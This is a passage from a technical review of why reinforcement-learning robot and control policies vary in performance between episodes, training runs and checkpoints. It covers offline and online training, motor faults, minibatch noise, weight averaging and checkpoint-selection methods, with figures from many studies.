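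In the rest of the table, online SAC varied far more on Hopper than TD3+BC trained on expert data. On HalfCheetah, TD3+BC varied about as much as online TD3, relative to the mean, when trained on expert data, and less when trained on medium data. Replacing expert data with medium data raised TD3+BC's variation from 3% to 20% on Hopper but caused no such increase on HalfCheetah. A fall ends an episode on Hopper, whereas HalfCheetah's recorded episodes all last 1,000 steps, so these results are consistent with the idea that training on mediocre data leaves a policy close to falling.

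Each cell gives one mean and one standard deviation, so it doesn't show how much a second training run would have changed them. The means of the offline and online policies also aren't matched. On HalfCheetah, the offline policies were trained on data from an expert that was much faster than any of the online policies, so this time the percentages make the offline policies look better.

The experiments by Chan and colleagues and by Flageat and colleagues, described earlier, also included online policies that varied a good deal between episodes. Chan and colleagues' result suggests that online training doesn't guarantee a steady policy, but it doesn't show that an offline policy would have been steadier, because they compared online algorithms only with each other. The paper on TD7, the successor to TD3, shows that online TD3 can also be unstable late in training, which a later section discusses.

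### Policies with faulty joints

Ayabe and colleagues simulated motor faults by multiplying each joint's torque by a factor that stayed fixed for the whole episode. The factors lay between 0.7 and 1.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for Ant. In one condition, they drew new random factors for every episode. In the other, they searched for the most harmful combination using differential evolution, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidate combinations and keeps those that lower the average return.

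Online TD3 on Hopper was almost perfectly repeatable without faults, at 3,439 ± 2, but returned 2,706 ± 1,130 with random faults. TD3+BC did worse with faults, at 2,027 ± 1,394. For a robot's owner, the increase in TD3's spread from 2 to 1,130 may matter more than the difference between the two algorithms, because it shows that a policy can be extremely consistent on one exact robot and very inconsistent on a slightly different one.

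The next table gives mean returns under the most harmful faults.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, online | 487 | 3,713 | 685 |
| TD3+BC, expert data | 424 | 1,227 | −1,209 |
| TD3+BC, medium-expert data | 500 | 2,273 | 1,837 |
| TD3+BC, medium data | 741 | 3,568 | 1,206 |

A policy's vulnerability seems to depend at least as much on the choice of training data as on whether it trained offline. Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are more vulnerable than online ones, and TD3+BC trained on expert data looks much more vulnerable on HalfCheetah and Ant. With medium data, however, it beat online TD3 on two robots and nearly equalled it on the third. Online PPO did best on HalfCheetah (5,985) and Ant (2,654), but not on Hopper (346).

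Ayabe and colleagues attribute the benefit of medium data to its broader coverage of states and actions, which fits Fujimoto and Gu's explanation. Speed could also contribute, since the medium-data policy on HalfCheetah ran at about half the expert's pace and a slower gait may be harder to disrupt. An experiment with slow but narrow data would help to separate the effects of coverage and speed.

Adding random faults to the expert data made little difference. Adding harmful faults reduced TD3+BC's return on Hopper to 353 ± 5, even when the test had no faults. The altered data contained the changed actions but not their consequences, so the policy could not learn how to recover. Online training supplies that information automatically.

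### The survival instinct

Li and colleagues argue almost the opposite of Fujimoto and Gu: that offline training can make a policy safer. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, which means that they assign low values to actions whose results the data don't show. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_c \le 0.$$

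$V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the expected discounted sum of the rewards in the dataset. $V^\pi_c$ is the expected discounted sum of a cost, which is 1 when the policy's state and action lie outside the data and 0 otherwise. The cost is never negative, so the constraint requires the policy to stay within the data for the whole episode. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. The chance of leaving the data shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The proof assumes that the data cover everything an optimal policy would do.

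If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay among them, the trained policy will be safe with high probability even when the rewards are wrong. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a key and some lava. Recorded attempts that touched the lava stopped early, and those that reached the key lasted longest. A pessimistic algorithm favours long recorded attempts because it assigns a low value to whatever follows the end of a short one. It found the key whether the rewards were all zero, random, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. Behaviour cloning failed because it copies each action without accounting for where the action leads.

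The effect also appeared on simulated robots. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies in total. On the walking tasks, they used ten seeds and tested each final policy over 50 episodes. Two strongly pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, kept the Hopper and Walker2D robots upright for longer whatever rewards they learned from. In a separate set of safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every step that broke a safety rule and trained the same two algorithms on the remaining data. The resulting policies performed comparably to those from specialised safe algorithms, except on tasks that involved moving in circles, where they broke the safety rules more.

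These results don't refute Fujimoto and Gu. Li and colleagues measured average scores and episode lengths, which don't measure differences between late checkpoints and give little information about the worst of ten episodes. They did not test TD3+BC or Fisher-BRC, and CQL often kept the robot upright only about as long as the policy that had collected the data. TD3+BC's penalty compares actions only in recorded states and doesn't directly discourage a policy from drifting into unrecorded ones, so TD3+BC may lack much of the survival instinct.

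The work does challenge the claim that instability is common to all offline training. Leaving the data is dangerous according to both papers, but they differ on whether an offline policy will leave it, which probably depends on the algorithm and the dataset. With the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2D, wrong rewards generally produced worse policies than true ones. These data contain many different behaviours, so a policy could stay within them and still perform badly. Broad data therefore weakened the protection against wrong rewards, although they seemed to help against faulty joints. Staying close to the data also gives no protection if the recorded behaviour is unsafe.

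### Adding some online training

If policies vary because they never acted in the environment during training, a short period of online training should reduce the variation. Beeson and Montana trained their offline TD3+BC policies online for another 250,000 steps, gradually halving the weight of the cloning penalty. In a separate experiment, they continued training offline for 250,000 updates, with the critic frozen and, on most datasets, the penalty cut to a fifth. Of the twelve datasets, the table covers the six on which the original policies' scores had a standard deviation above 5.

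| Dataset | Original offline policy | More offline training | Online training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 56.6 ± 9.4 | 100.1 ± 2.8 | 93.7 ± 20.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 55.2 ± 24.6 | 100.5 ± 1.2 | 102.8 ± 1.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 101.6 ± 23.2 | 103.9 ± 15.9 | 110.8 ± 6.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 91.5 ± 15.8 | 91.9 ± 11.1 | 96.2 ± 1.3 |
| Walker2D, medium | 83.3 ± 7.0 | 89.1 ± 1.7 | 105.5 ± 2.6 |
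| Walker2D, medium-replay | 82.5 ± 13.6 | 87.9 ± 2.8 | 106.6 ± 2.9 |

Online training reduced the variation on five of the six datasets, as Fujimoto and Gu's explanation predicts, but additional offline training reduced it on all six. A policy can evidently become much steadier without acting in the environment, at least if it starts out unsteady. Some decrease was likely by chance, since these six datasets had the largest spreads to begin with. Beeson and Montana also chose different settings for a few datasets, and such choices usually depend on test scores from the simulator, which a strictly offline user would not have.

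Continuing to train an offline-trained policy online can make its performance less stable. In *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), TD3+BC remained stable when its training continued online, but plain TD3, starting from an offline-trained policy, suffered sudden collapses in performance. Changing the mixture of old and new data did not prevent them. Without TD3+BC's behaviour-cloning penalty, the policy can quickly move towards actions whose value its critic overestimates. TD3 is therefore not a safe choice for finetuning an offline-trained policy, even though it looked steady in the 2021 comparison.

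### Variation between offline runs and checkpoints

In *SelfBC*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) proposed an algorithm that keeps a policy close to a slow-moving average of its own earlier versions rather than to the recorded actions. The algorithm needs a reasonable starting policy, so they first trained several with a more conventional offline method. On Walker2D's medium data, five runs, each starting from a different one of these policies, scored 85.7 ± 17.9.

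They then picked two starting policies by hand, one because it led to good results and one because it led to bad results, and ran the algorithm from each with five seeds. The mean score was 99.1 ± 0.6 from the good start and 60.5 ± 37.2 from the bad one. With a standard deviation of 37, some runs from the bad start must have scored far above 60 and others far below. An offline user could not have picked the good start, because that required trying policies in the simulator.

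The gap is unusual, however. On the other five datasets where Liu and colleagues made this comparison, the good and bad starts differed by 0.1 to 7.2 points. They also found a remedy that doesn't require hand-picking a starting policy. Training from five starting policies together, with each run staying close to the average action of all five slow-moving policies, gave a score of 100.0 ± 1.4.

Two policies from a single offline run can have nearly the same average but very different consistency. *NFQ2.0* (2025) trained policies offline to swing up a pole on a cart and then balance it. After about 88 updates, the policy's swing-up measure was 68.4 ± 3.67. After about 264 updates, the mean was almost the same but the spread was four times as large, at 68.8 ± 14.63. The steadier policy was worse at holding the pole upright afterwards, so it isn't clearly the better choice.

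Even measuring the variation is hard on a working industrial system. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control*, Li, Benosman and colleagues (2026) used past records from a large Amazon warehouse to train policies that adjust the speed of its package-labelling machines (SLAM stands for scan, label, apply and manifest). They trained CQL, BCQ and TD3+BC with five seeds each but did not run any of the policies in the warehouse, so all their results are estimates from recorded data. The table shows the lowest and highest seed results for each algorithm, as a percentage change from the existing controller.

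| Estimated change | CQL | BCQ | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run reward | +19.4 to +26.9 | +10.1 to +10.9 | +8.6 to +10.7 |
| Immediate reward | −225.8 to +17.0 | −2.3 to +4.1 | −12.4 to +0.6 |
| Time spent slowing the machines | −9.1 to −1.5 | −8.1 to −7.3 | −3.9 to +5.4 |

CQL, the study's main candidate, has the best long-run estimates, but its immediate rewards differ enormously between seeds. Two of its policies look interchangeable by their long-run estimates of +22.7% and +21.7%, but their immediate rewards are −217% and +17%. The average reduction of 3.2% in slowing time is also misleading, because four seeds achieved less than 2% and one achieved 9.1%.

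The estimates may be wrong. The long-run figures come from fitted Q evaluation, which trains a separate network on the records to predict each policy's future rewards. This method rated TD3+BC about 10% better than the existing controller, but a simulator the team trained on the same records rated it worse. Both methods ranked CQL first, which is some reassurance, but both have to extrapolate when a policy takes actions that are rare in the records. The study also has no online policy for comparison, so it can show that offline runs differ, but not that online runs would differ less.

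### Whether anyone has repeated the original measurements

No published study seems to repeat Fujimoto and Gu's two measurements, on either the original algorithms or newer ones, though a repeat could easily be hidden in an appendix. Later papers have mostly used their own measures. *B3C* (2025), on offline training for teams of agents, compared the worst of five seeds under different algorithms and found that its method of limiting the critic's estimates improved the worst seed. This comparison doesn't measure variation between episodes, since a robot trained with a poor seed might still perform identically in every episode.

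Repeating the worst-episode measurement should now take fairly little compute. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* released all 162,864 of its trained policies with their settings and scores. About 110,000 of them control robots or other systems with continuous actions. Running a selection of these for 100 episodes each would show which offline algorithms and datasets produce large deviations, without any new training. The online half of the comparison would still need new policies, trained to similar average returns. Repeating the worst-period measurement would also require retraining the offline algorithms and saving their late checkpoints.

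## Finding out why performance varies

Each cause of variation needs a different remedy. If a robot falls because training happened to stop after a bad update, more data won't help much, but choosing another checkpoint might, unless every checkpoint from that run is poor. To find the cause, an evaluator can start with everything fixed and then change one thing at a time.

### Five tests, cheapest first

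The first three tests in this table need no new training, provided that the training run saved its late checkpoints.

| Test | What changes | What a wider spread points to |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one checkpoint from one starting state | Nothing, on purpose | Randomly sampled actions, or a simulator or robot that doesn't repeat exactly |
| Vary the starting state | Starting position and velocity | Small differences that grow during the episode, or a few difficult starting states |
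| Compare neighbouring checkpoints from the same starting states | A few training updates | Noise from random minibatches |
| Retrain on the same data with a new seed | Initial weights and order of minibatches | Training that sometimes fails or settles on a different behaviour |
| Retrain on new data | The dataset | Too little data, or data that miss important situations |

Each test still contains the variation from the earlier ones, so the evaluator should look at how much the spread increases.

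A deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator should show a spread of exactly zero in the first test. If it doesn't, the evaluation code is probably still sampling actions, or part of the simulator doesn't reset between episodes. A physical robot never repeats an episode exactly. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of imitation learning on a low-cost robot arm, tested one checkpoint twice, six days apart. The checkpoint succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts the first time and 2 of 10 the second. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, so it's unclear whether anything about the arm or its surroundings had changed.

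If returns vary with the starting state, the evaluator can record which states led to a fall, then run a neighbouring checkpoint from all the same starting states. Falls from the same states suggest that those states are difficult, while falls from different ones suggest that the policy is sensitive to small differences wherever it starts.

Retraining on the same data is straightforward only offline. Online, a new seed leads to a different policy, which collects different data, so the last two tests become one. The machine and the code version should also stay the same. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) retrained behaviour-cloning policies on another machine with newer code, keeping the seeds and data unchanged, and the average success rate fell by two to three percentage points.

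### How a small error grows

A policy responds to the results of its own earlier actions, so one slightly wrong action can lead to another. Suppose that this makes a small deviation, such as an unusual tilt of the torso, grow by 5% per step. After 100 steps, or 0.8 seconds on Walker2D, it is

$$1.05^{100} \approx 131$$

times larger. At this rate, a tilt of 0.005 radians, the most that Walker2D's random starting noise can produce, would reach the limit of one radian after 109 steps and end the episode. If the policy instead corrected 5% of the deviation at every step, less than 1% of it would remain after 100 steps.

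The policy also makes new errors at each step. If these errors are all the same size and deviations grow by 5% per step, the total deviation after 100 steps is about 2,600 times a single error. If deviations instead shrink by 5% per step, the total never exceeds 20 times a single error. The behaviour cloning loss measures only the size of the new errors, so two policies with the same loss can have very different returns.

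Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, proved how large this mismatch can be. They constructed a simple control problem with episodes of $H$ steps, and changed the expert's actions slightly, by an amount that depends on a small number $\delta$. The behaviour-cloning loss is then at most of order $H\delta^2$, but for the most harmful such change the lost reward is at least of order

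$$H\left(e^{cH\delta} - 1\right),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Doubling the length of the episode doubles the limit on the loss but squares the exponential term. Other changes of the same size do no such harm. Block and colleagues suspect that training keeps moving between harmless and harmful versions of a policy because the loss barely distinguishes them.

### Single updates that change the return

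Block and colleagues trained a Walker2D expert with SAC, turned off its random sampling and recorded 1,000 episodes. They cloned the expert from 900 of these and used the other 100 to measure the loss. Every 5,000 updates, they ran the cloned policy from the same 20 starting states. The loss fell smoothly while the mean return swung up and down. Over one stretch of 10,000 updates, they evaluated the policy after every update. The return varied by more than half of its maximum, while the loss varied by less than 1% of its range. None of the 20 starting states was much harder than the others, so difficult starting states can't explain the swings.

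Block and colleagues then tested whether the swings came from a lack of data or from noise in the updates. They had already made the task about as easy as possible, with a deterministic expert, a deterministic simulator, and a network large enough to represent the expert exactly. In one experiment they also supplied newly recorded expert episodes throughout training, so that the data never ran out, but the swings continued.

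Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training procedure. Standard ways of preventing overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not stop the swings in performance, and neither did switching to a transformer. Larger minibatches helped, as did a learning rate that fell faster towards zero. Both reduce the random part of each update without adding data. They concluded that minibatch noise causes the swings and that feedback between the robot and the policy amplifies it.

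However, even unlimited expert data don't show how to recover from errors if the expert never makes any. In a small additional experiment, Block and colleagues disturbed the expert while recording it, so that the data included its corrections, and the swings became much smaller. It seems that minibatch noise causes the small errors, while the choice of data affects how fast they grow. This is compatible with Fujimoto and Gu's hypothesis about distribution shift.

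The effect also depends on the robot. The swings were much milder on the four-legged Ant and on a simulated humanoid than on Walker2D.

### Why averaging the weights helps

The most effective remedy was to average the network's weights over recent updates. After each update, the averaged weights $\tilde\theta$ move a small fraction $\gamma_{\text{avg}}$ of the way towards the current weights $\theta$:

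$$\tilde\theta \leftarrow (1-\gamma_{\text{avg}})\,\tilde\theta + \gamma_{\text{avg}}\,\theta.$$

Training continues with the ordinary weights, and the robot uses the averaged ones. For each network, Block and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest mean return during the middle half of training. Averaging reduced this gap from 19% of the expert's return to 3% for their standard network, and from 65% to 10% for the least stable transformer. For two of the smallest networks, the gap only fell from 61% to 52% and from 64% to 60%. Those networks learned slowly, so part of their gap probably came from real improvement.

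Block and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging with a "cliff". Suppose that a policy has a single weight whose best value is 0, and that the robot falls whenever the weight is more than 0.1 away from it. With a constant learning rate of 0.01 and random noise of standard deviation 1 in each gradient, the weight keeps moving around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so about 16% of checkpoints make the robot fall. Averaging with $\gamma_{\text{avg}} = 0.001$ cuts the standard deviation to about 0.02, and fewer than one checkpoint in 300,000 makes it fall. The loss changes very little in either case.

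Lowering the learning rate during training has a similar effect because it makes the random steps smaller. Most of Block and colleagues' networks matched the expert at the very end of training even without averaging, because the learning rate had reached zero by then. TD3+BC normally keeps its learning rate constant, which may partly explain the worst-period deviations that Fujimoto and Gu observed.

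The same thing happens in much larger models. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained π0.5, a robot model with about four billion parameters, to move a chess king between named squares, and tested each checkpoint in 1,000 simulated attempts. They continued training from a checkpoint that succeeded 29% of the time, using two learning rate schedules for the same number of updates. Success rose to 49% with a constant learning rate and to 60% with one that fell to zero. Averaging the weights over those updates gave 57%. They trained each configuration only once, so 60% and 57% are too close to rank.

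Neither the loss nor the error on recorded actions reliably shows which checkpoint is best. When Kripner and Straka trained on 100 demonstrations, the loss on held-out data was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the success rate was still zero. The loss had more than doubled by the end of training, when the success rate reached 10%. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports a similar result from a physical arm. Error on held-out actions fell as the number of demonstrations rose, but it had no relation to success among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations.

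### Measuring how close a policy is to failing

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) adapted the comparison of neighbouring checkpoints to measure one policy. They made many different single updates, each starting from the same saved policy, and recorded the return after each one, as Jabs and colleagues did in a later experiment. These returns form the policy's post-update return distribution.

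Rahn and colleagues measured this distribution for 600 policies on each simulated robot, saving ten checkpoints from each of 20 runs of TD3, SAC and PPO. They applied 1,000 separate updates to every policy and always ran the result from the same starting state, without random actions. To describe the lower tail, they used the left-tail probability,

$$\text{LTP} = P\left(0 \le R < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mode}(R)\right),$$

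where $R$ is the return after an update and the mode is its most common value. If a policy usually returns 4,500 and 30 of its 1,000 updates give less than 2,250, its LTP is 3%.

All three algorithms produced policies with long lower tails, and in the worst cases roughly one update in ten halved the return. Policies with the same mean often had very different tails. For example, Rahn and colleagues show two SAC policies for the one-legged Hopper with similar returns. One hopped upright, and almost any update left its return unchanged. The other leaned into a curved posture that was sometimes faster but often failed after an update. LTP, like the worst-episode deviation, is only useful alongside the mean.

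A further experiment compared good and bad episodes from the same neighbourhood, using TD3 policies known to have a lower tail of returns. The two episodes in a pair usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing robot made a misstep. The walker then fell, which ended the episode. HalfCheetah, whose episodes can't end in a fall, instead got stuck in a position that earned little reward, although it sometimes recovered. So the bad updates mostly produced a gait that was just as good until one step went wrong, and the average reward per step up to that point would not have predicted the fall.

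The choice of starting state did not explain the long tails. Rahn and colleagues also found them when they repeated the measurement on Ant and the walker from states that TD3 had visited at different times during training.

Another of their experiments, which mixed the weights of two policies in different proportions, helps explain why averaging recent weights is safe. When both policies came from the same run, the mixtures mostly performed about as well as the originals, even with 100,000 updates between them. Mixtures of policies from different runs often performed much worse, so averaging the weights of separately trained walkers is a bad idea.

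### When small changes have no predictable effect

An ordinary smooth function changes less and less as the change in its input shrinks. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, worked out when this can stop being true of a policy's return. Differences between episodes grow by a factor of $e^\kappa$ per step, where $\kappa$ is the Lyapunov exponent from the background section. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks the importance of each later step. If $\gamma e^\kappa$ is below 1, discounting wins and the discounted return $J$ behaves normally. If it is above 1, the best general guarantee is

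$$|J(\theta') - J(\theta)| \le C\,\|\theta' - \theta\|^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\kappa},$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two nearby sets of parameters, $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is less than 1.

If errors grow by 5% per step and $\gamma$ has its usual value of 0.99, $\alpha$ is 0.21. Making a parameter change 1,000 times smaller then lowers the upper limit on its effect by a factor of only about four. In the extreme case, a graph of the return looks jagged at every magnification and has no slope for training to use.

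This result assumes an episode that never ends. Wang and colleagues point out that the slope always exists if the episode has a fixed time limit and the physics is smooth. Contact between a foot and the floor isn't smooth, though. Even if it were, the slope could be far too steep to be useful, because growth of 5% per step would multiply a difference by more than $10^{21}$ over the 1,000 steps of a Walker2D episode if nothing stopped it.

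They also describe a test that works on any policy. The evaluator adds random noise to the policy's parameters, records the variance of the return, and repeats this with several sizes of noise. On a logarithmic plot of variance against the standard deviation of the noise, a smooth return gives a slope of about 2 and a jagged one gives a smaller slope. The slope was 1.98 for a simple pendulum. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with chaotic motion, the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.43. Hopper's slope was also far below 2.

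Wang and colleagues ran these tests on networks with random weights, so the results are better evidence about the tasks than about trained policies. Rahn and colleagues found both smooth and noisy neighbourhoods among trained policies for the same robot, often within a single run, so a chaotic task evidently doesn't make every good policy fragile.

### Training runs that never recover

A new seed can produce a run that fails altogether. Bjorck and colleagues trained their image-based controller 40 times on each of five tasks. On some tasks, including the walker, a few failed runs caused most of the variance. Most runs that had made no progress after 500 episodes also made none in the next 500.

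Besides the initial weights, they ruled out two other plausible causes:

- **Poor image features.** Starting with an image-processing network from a successful run did not solve the problem. The standard deviation between runs, averaged over the five tasks, only went from 181 to 174.
- **An unforgiving task.** They replaced some of a trained policy's actions with random ones, and its score declined gradually as the share of random actions increased.

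The second result seems to conflict with the sudden falls that Rahn and colleagues saw. But in Bjorck and colleagues' walker task, a fall does not end the episode, so the robot can get up and keep earning reward.

They did find a cause in the network's output. The actor's last operation is tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. When its input is far from 0, the output stays close to one of these limits and hardly responds to changes in the weights. At an output of 0.999, the learning signal passing through tanh is 500 times weaker than at 0. All the runs seemed to start in this state. Most left it, but the failed runs kept sending near-maximum commands to the joints throughout training.

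Several fixes follow from this diagnosis. The simplest is to rescale the last hidden layer's vector of activations so that its length is always 1. The table compares this fix with other changes, using 40 runs per task for the original algorithm and ten for each change.

| Change to the algorithm | Mean score, five tasks | Standard deviation between runs, five tasks | Standard deviation, walker only |
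|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 | 350 |
| Rescale activations in the actor | 478 | 84 | 8 |
| Rescale activations in actor and critic | 568 | 92 | 7 |
| Penalise large inputs to tanh | 468 | 100 | 15 |
| Increase the learning rate gradually at the start | 384 | 169 | 423 |
| Limit the size of each gradient | 351 | 188 | 425 |
| Start with smaller weights in the last layer | 279 | 199 | 444 |

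The original walker scores suggest that about a fifth of runs failed. At that rate, ten runs would include no failures 11% of the time by chance. But Bjorck and colleagues also trained a version that combined rescaling, the penalty and some extra training of the image features, and they ran it 40 times. Its standard deviation on the walker was 6, which is too low for even one run to have failed. The average score over the five tasks rose from 405 to 594.

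The fix doesn't work for every algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, then repeated the experiment with rescaled activations. The variation between runs narrowed for PPO but mostly stayed the same or grew for SAC. SAC gets extra reward for keeping its actions random, which may already protect it from getting stuck at the limits. On one pendulum task, 30% of the ordinary PPO runs failed, and their scores fell outside the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean.

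### Separating the seed from the data

A seed that does well in one training run won't necessarily do well in another. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* reports training a method called Diffusion Policy with several seeds. With 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and another in none. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed succeeded in 3 and the second in 7, but the second seed's checkpoint dropped to 2 in a repeat test.

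Seeds sometimes matter less than this. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), a study of offline algorithms that learn to reach specified goals, found standard deviations between seeds of only about five to seven percentage points in four simulated environments.

The retraining test needs independently collected data. Training on different random subsets of one dataset takes less work, but the subsets share whatever is wrong with the original recording. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* measured the difference for its computer-operating agent. On the hardest task, where scores ran from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of scores was 0.36 across independently collected datasets and 0.18 across subsets of a single dataset. Three of ten runs on independent datasets scored below 0.10, but none of the 24 runs on subsets did. A robotics team that recorded all its demonstrations in one afternoon and retrained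 only on subsets of them could likewise miss its policy's worst failures.

### Causes that online and offline training share

Rahn and colleagues also checked whether behaviour cloning gives steadier policies than online TD3. They took five policies from each of ten TD3 runs per robot and trained a clone of each on all the states TD3 had visited up to that point, paired with the actions the chosen policy would take there. The clones performed about as well as the originals, so this comparison isn't weakened by differences in average performance, as most others are. The average left-tail probability was also about the same. But on the walker, the clones' left-tail probabilities had a correlation of only 0.22 with the originals', so copying a steady policy did not reliably produce another steady one.

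Both kinds of training therefore share at least two causes of variation, the random minibatches and the feedback that amplifies small errors. The clones' data included TD3's early stumbles, each paired with a better action. A recording of a flawless expert would lack these examples. Offline training on such broad data was apparently no less steady than online training, at least in how policies responded to one more update. Rahn and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of training on how much a fixed policy's results vary between episodes.

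Block and colleagues had the impression that minibatch noise does less damage in online reinforcement learning, but they did not test this systematically. If they are right, that would fit Fujimoto and Gu's explanation of why offline policies vary more. However, a policy that gets worse during online training also collects worse data. The runs with saturated actions came from online training, and it's not yet clear how often offline runs fail for the same reason.

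## Choosing a checkpoint and training for steadier performance

A training run of a million steps with an evaluation every 5,000 steps produces 200 checkpoints, but a robot can run only one. A developer can search these checkpoints for a good one, or change the training so that more of them are good. The table lists the remedies this section covers.

| Remedy | Variation it mainly reduces | Main cost |
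|---|---|---|
| Choose the checkpoint with the highest mean in separate test episodes | Between checkpoints | Extra test episodes |
| Choose the checkpoint with the best worst episode | Between checkpoints, and possibly between episodes | Slower early learning |
| Replace the old policy only after a statistical test | Between checkpoints | Test episodes for both policies |
| Estimate a policy's return from recorded data | None directly, but it can reject a poor policy | Hundreds of recorded episodes that training can't use |
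| Train for the worst episodes | Between episodes | Some average return, and often more training data |
| Penalise predictions with heavy tails | Between neighbouring checkpoints | A more complex critic, and worse results on some robots |

### Three rules for picking a checkpoint

Software libraries for reinforcement learning often select a checkpoint without the user noticing. Echevarrieta and colleagues found three rules in common use. The simplest selects the last checkpoint. Another selects the checkpoint with the best recent training episodes, which requires no extra evaluation but mixes returns from several versions of the policy. The third runs separate validation episodes and selects the checkpoint with the highest mean return.

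To compare the rules, the researchers trained PPO with 30 seeds on each of seven simulated tasks, including Walker2D. The training-data rule averaged the last 50 training episodes. The validation rule used five new episodes for each tested checkpoint, with the checkpoints spaced so that testing used about 20% as many resources as learning. The researchers treated each policy's mean return from 500 starting states as its true score. The validation rule had not used any of these states.

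They also measured how far each run had fallen from its best policy, which they call degradation:

$$\delta_t = \frac{J^*_t - J_t}{J^*_t - \min(J_t, \bar J_t)}.$$

Here $J_t$ is the current policy's mean return, $J^*_t$ is the best so far, and $\bar J_t$ is the average over all policies so far. If the best policy scored 4,500, the average is 2,500 and the current policy scores 3,000, then degradation is 1,500/2,000, or 0.75. Degradation is 0 when the current policy is the best yet, and 1 when it is no better than the run's average. Median degradation ranged from 0.02 on a lunar-landing task to 0.44 on Walker2D.

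The next table shows how often one rule chose a better policy than another, leaving out ties.

| Degradation | Validation beats last checkpoint | Validation beats training data | Training data beats last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% | 44% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% | 61% |
| Above 0.75 | 100% | 92% | 80% |

The 100% is weaker evidence for validation than it looks. High degradation means the last policy is far below the best one, so almost any sensible choice will beat the last one. The middle column is better evidence, because the definition of degradation doesn't involve the training-data rule.

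Win rates also don't measure how much better the chosen policy was. Echevarrieta and colleagues scored each choice on a scale from the worst policy of the run (0) to the best (1). They accounted for validation's test episodes by comparing its choice with the best policy that the same number of steps could have produced without testing. They split each run into three stages, which gave 21 combinations of task and stage. Validation had a median score of at least 0.75 in all 21, and each of the other rules did in 20. So the last checkpoint is usually a decent choice, and validation mostly helps in the runs where it isn't.

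Ranking checkpoints by their mean validation return can still favor an unsteady one. Policy A returns 50 in one episode out of ten and 100 in the rest, so it has a 59% chance of returning 100 in each of five validation episodes. When that happens, its validation mean is 100 and it ranks above policy B, which is much steadier and has the same true mean.

The study covered only PPO. TD3 and SAC update the policy far more often, so the same testing budget would cover a smaller share of their policies.

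### Why the winner needs new test episodes

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true mean of 90, and each evaluation has a standard error of 5. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winning checkpoint will appear to score about 97.7. It is no better than the other nine, and would average about 90 on new episodes. This selection bias grows with the number of candidates. The best of 200 such checkpoints would appear to score about 103.7.

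Choosing is still worthwhile if the checkpoints really differ. Suppose that their true means have a standard deviation $\tau$ and the evaluations a standard error $\sigma$, both normally distributed. On average, the fraction of the winner's lead that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\tau$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 5, the best of ten checkpoints appears to score about 100.9 but has a true mean of about 95.4. Choosing it gains the developer about five points, but publishing the winning score would overstate the result by about 5.5. The developer can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and reporting its mean score on another. Only the winner needs the second set, so running 100 new episodes is usually practical in a simulator.

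Selection bias can also affect training if the program keeps the best policy so far and compares each new one with it. A policy that was lucky in its test may have a score that better policies fail to beat. Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019), in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, studied this with a modified TD3. Ordinary TD3 trains its critic with a slow-moving copy of the policy. They instead kept this copy fixed and replaced it only when a new policy beat it in a Welch's t-test with 80–90% confidence, using ten episodes for each policy. They also tried two simpler versions that replaced the copy whenever the new mean was higher, either retesting the old policy each time or reusing its original score.

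On six simulated tasks with five seeds each, the t-test version varied least over time within a run. Plain TD3 learned faster at first, but the t-test version had the best average performance later on. Overall, keeping the original score prevented sudden drops about as well as the t-test did, though it was less stable on a pendulum-balancing task. The bias may have done little harm because a policy with an inflated score is hard to replace, and a policy that seldom changes will look stable.

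The tests can use a lot of data. On the one-legged Hopper, Tessler and colleagues tested after every 10,000 training steps. Twenty full-length episodes take 20,000 steps, so testing a good policy could take twice as many steps as the training between tests.

### Ranking checkpoints by their worst episode

Online TD3 can need this kind of protection. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained TD3 for five million steps. In the last million steps, after any evaluation, there was about a 30% chance that one or more of the next ten would be at least 50% worse. If these drops occurred independently, that would mean about one evaluation in 29 was that bad. Published training curves rarely show these drops because researchers usually average over several seeds and then smooth the result.

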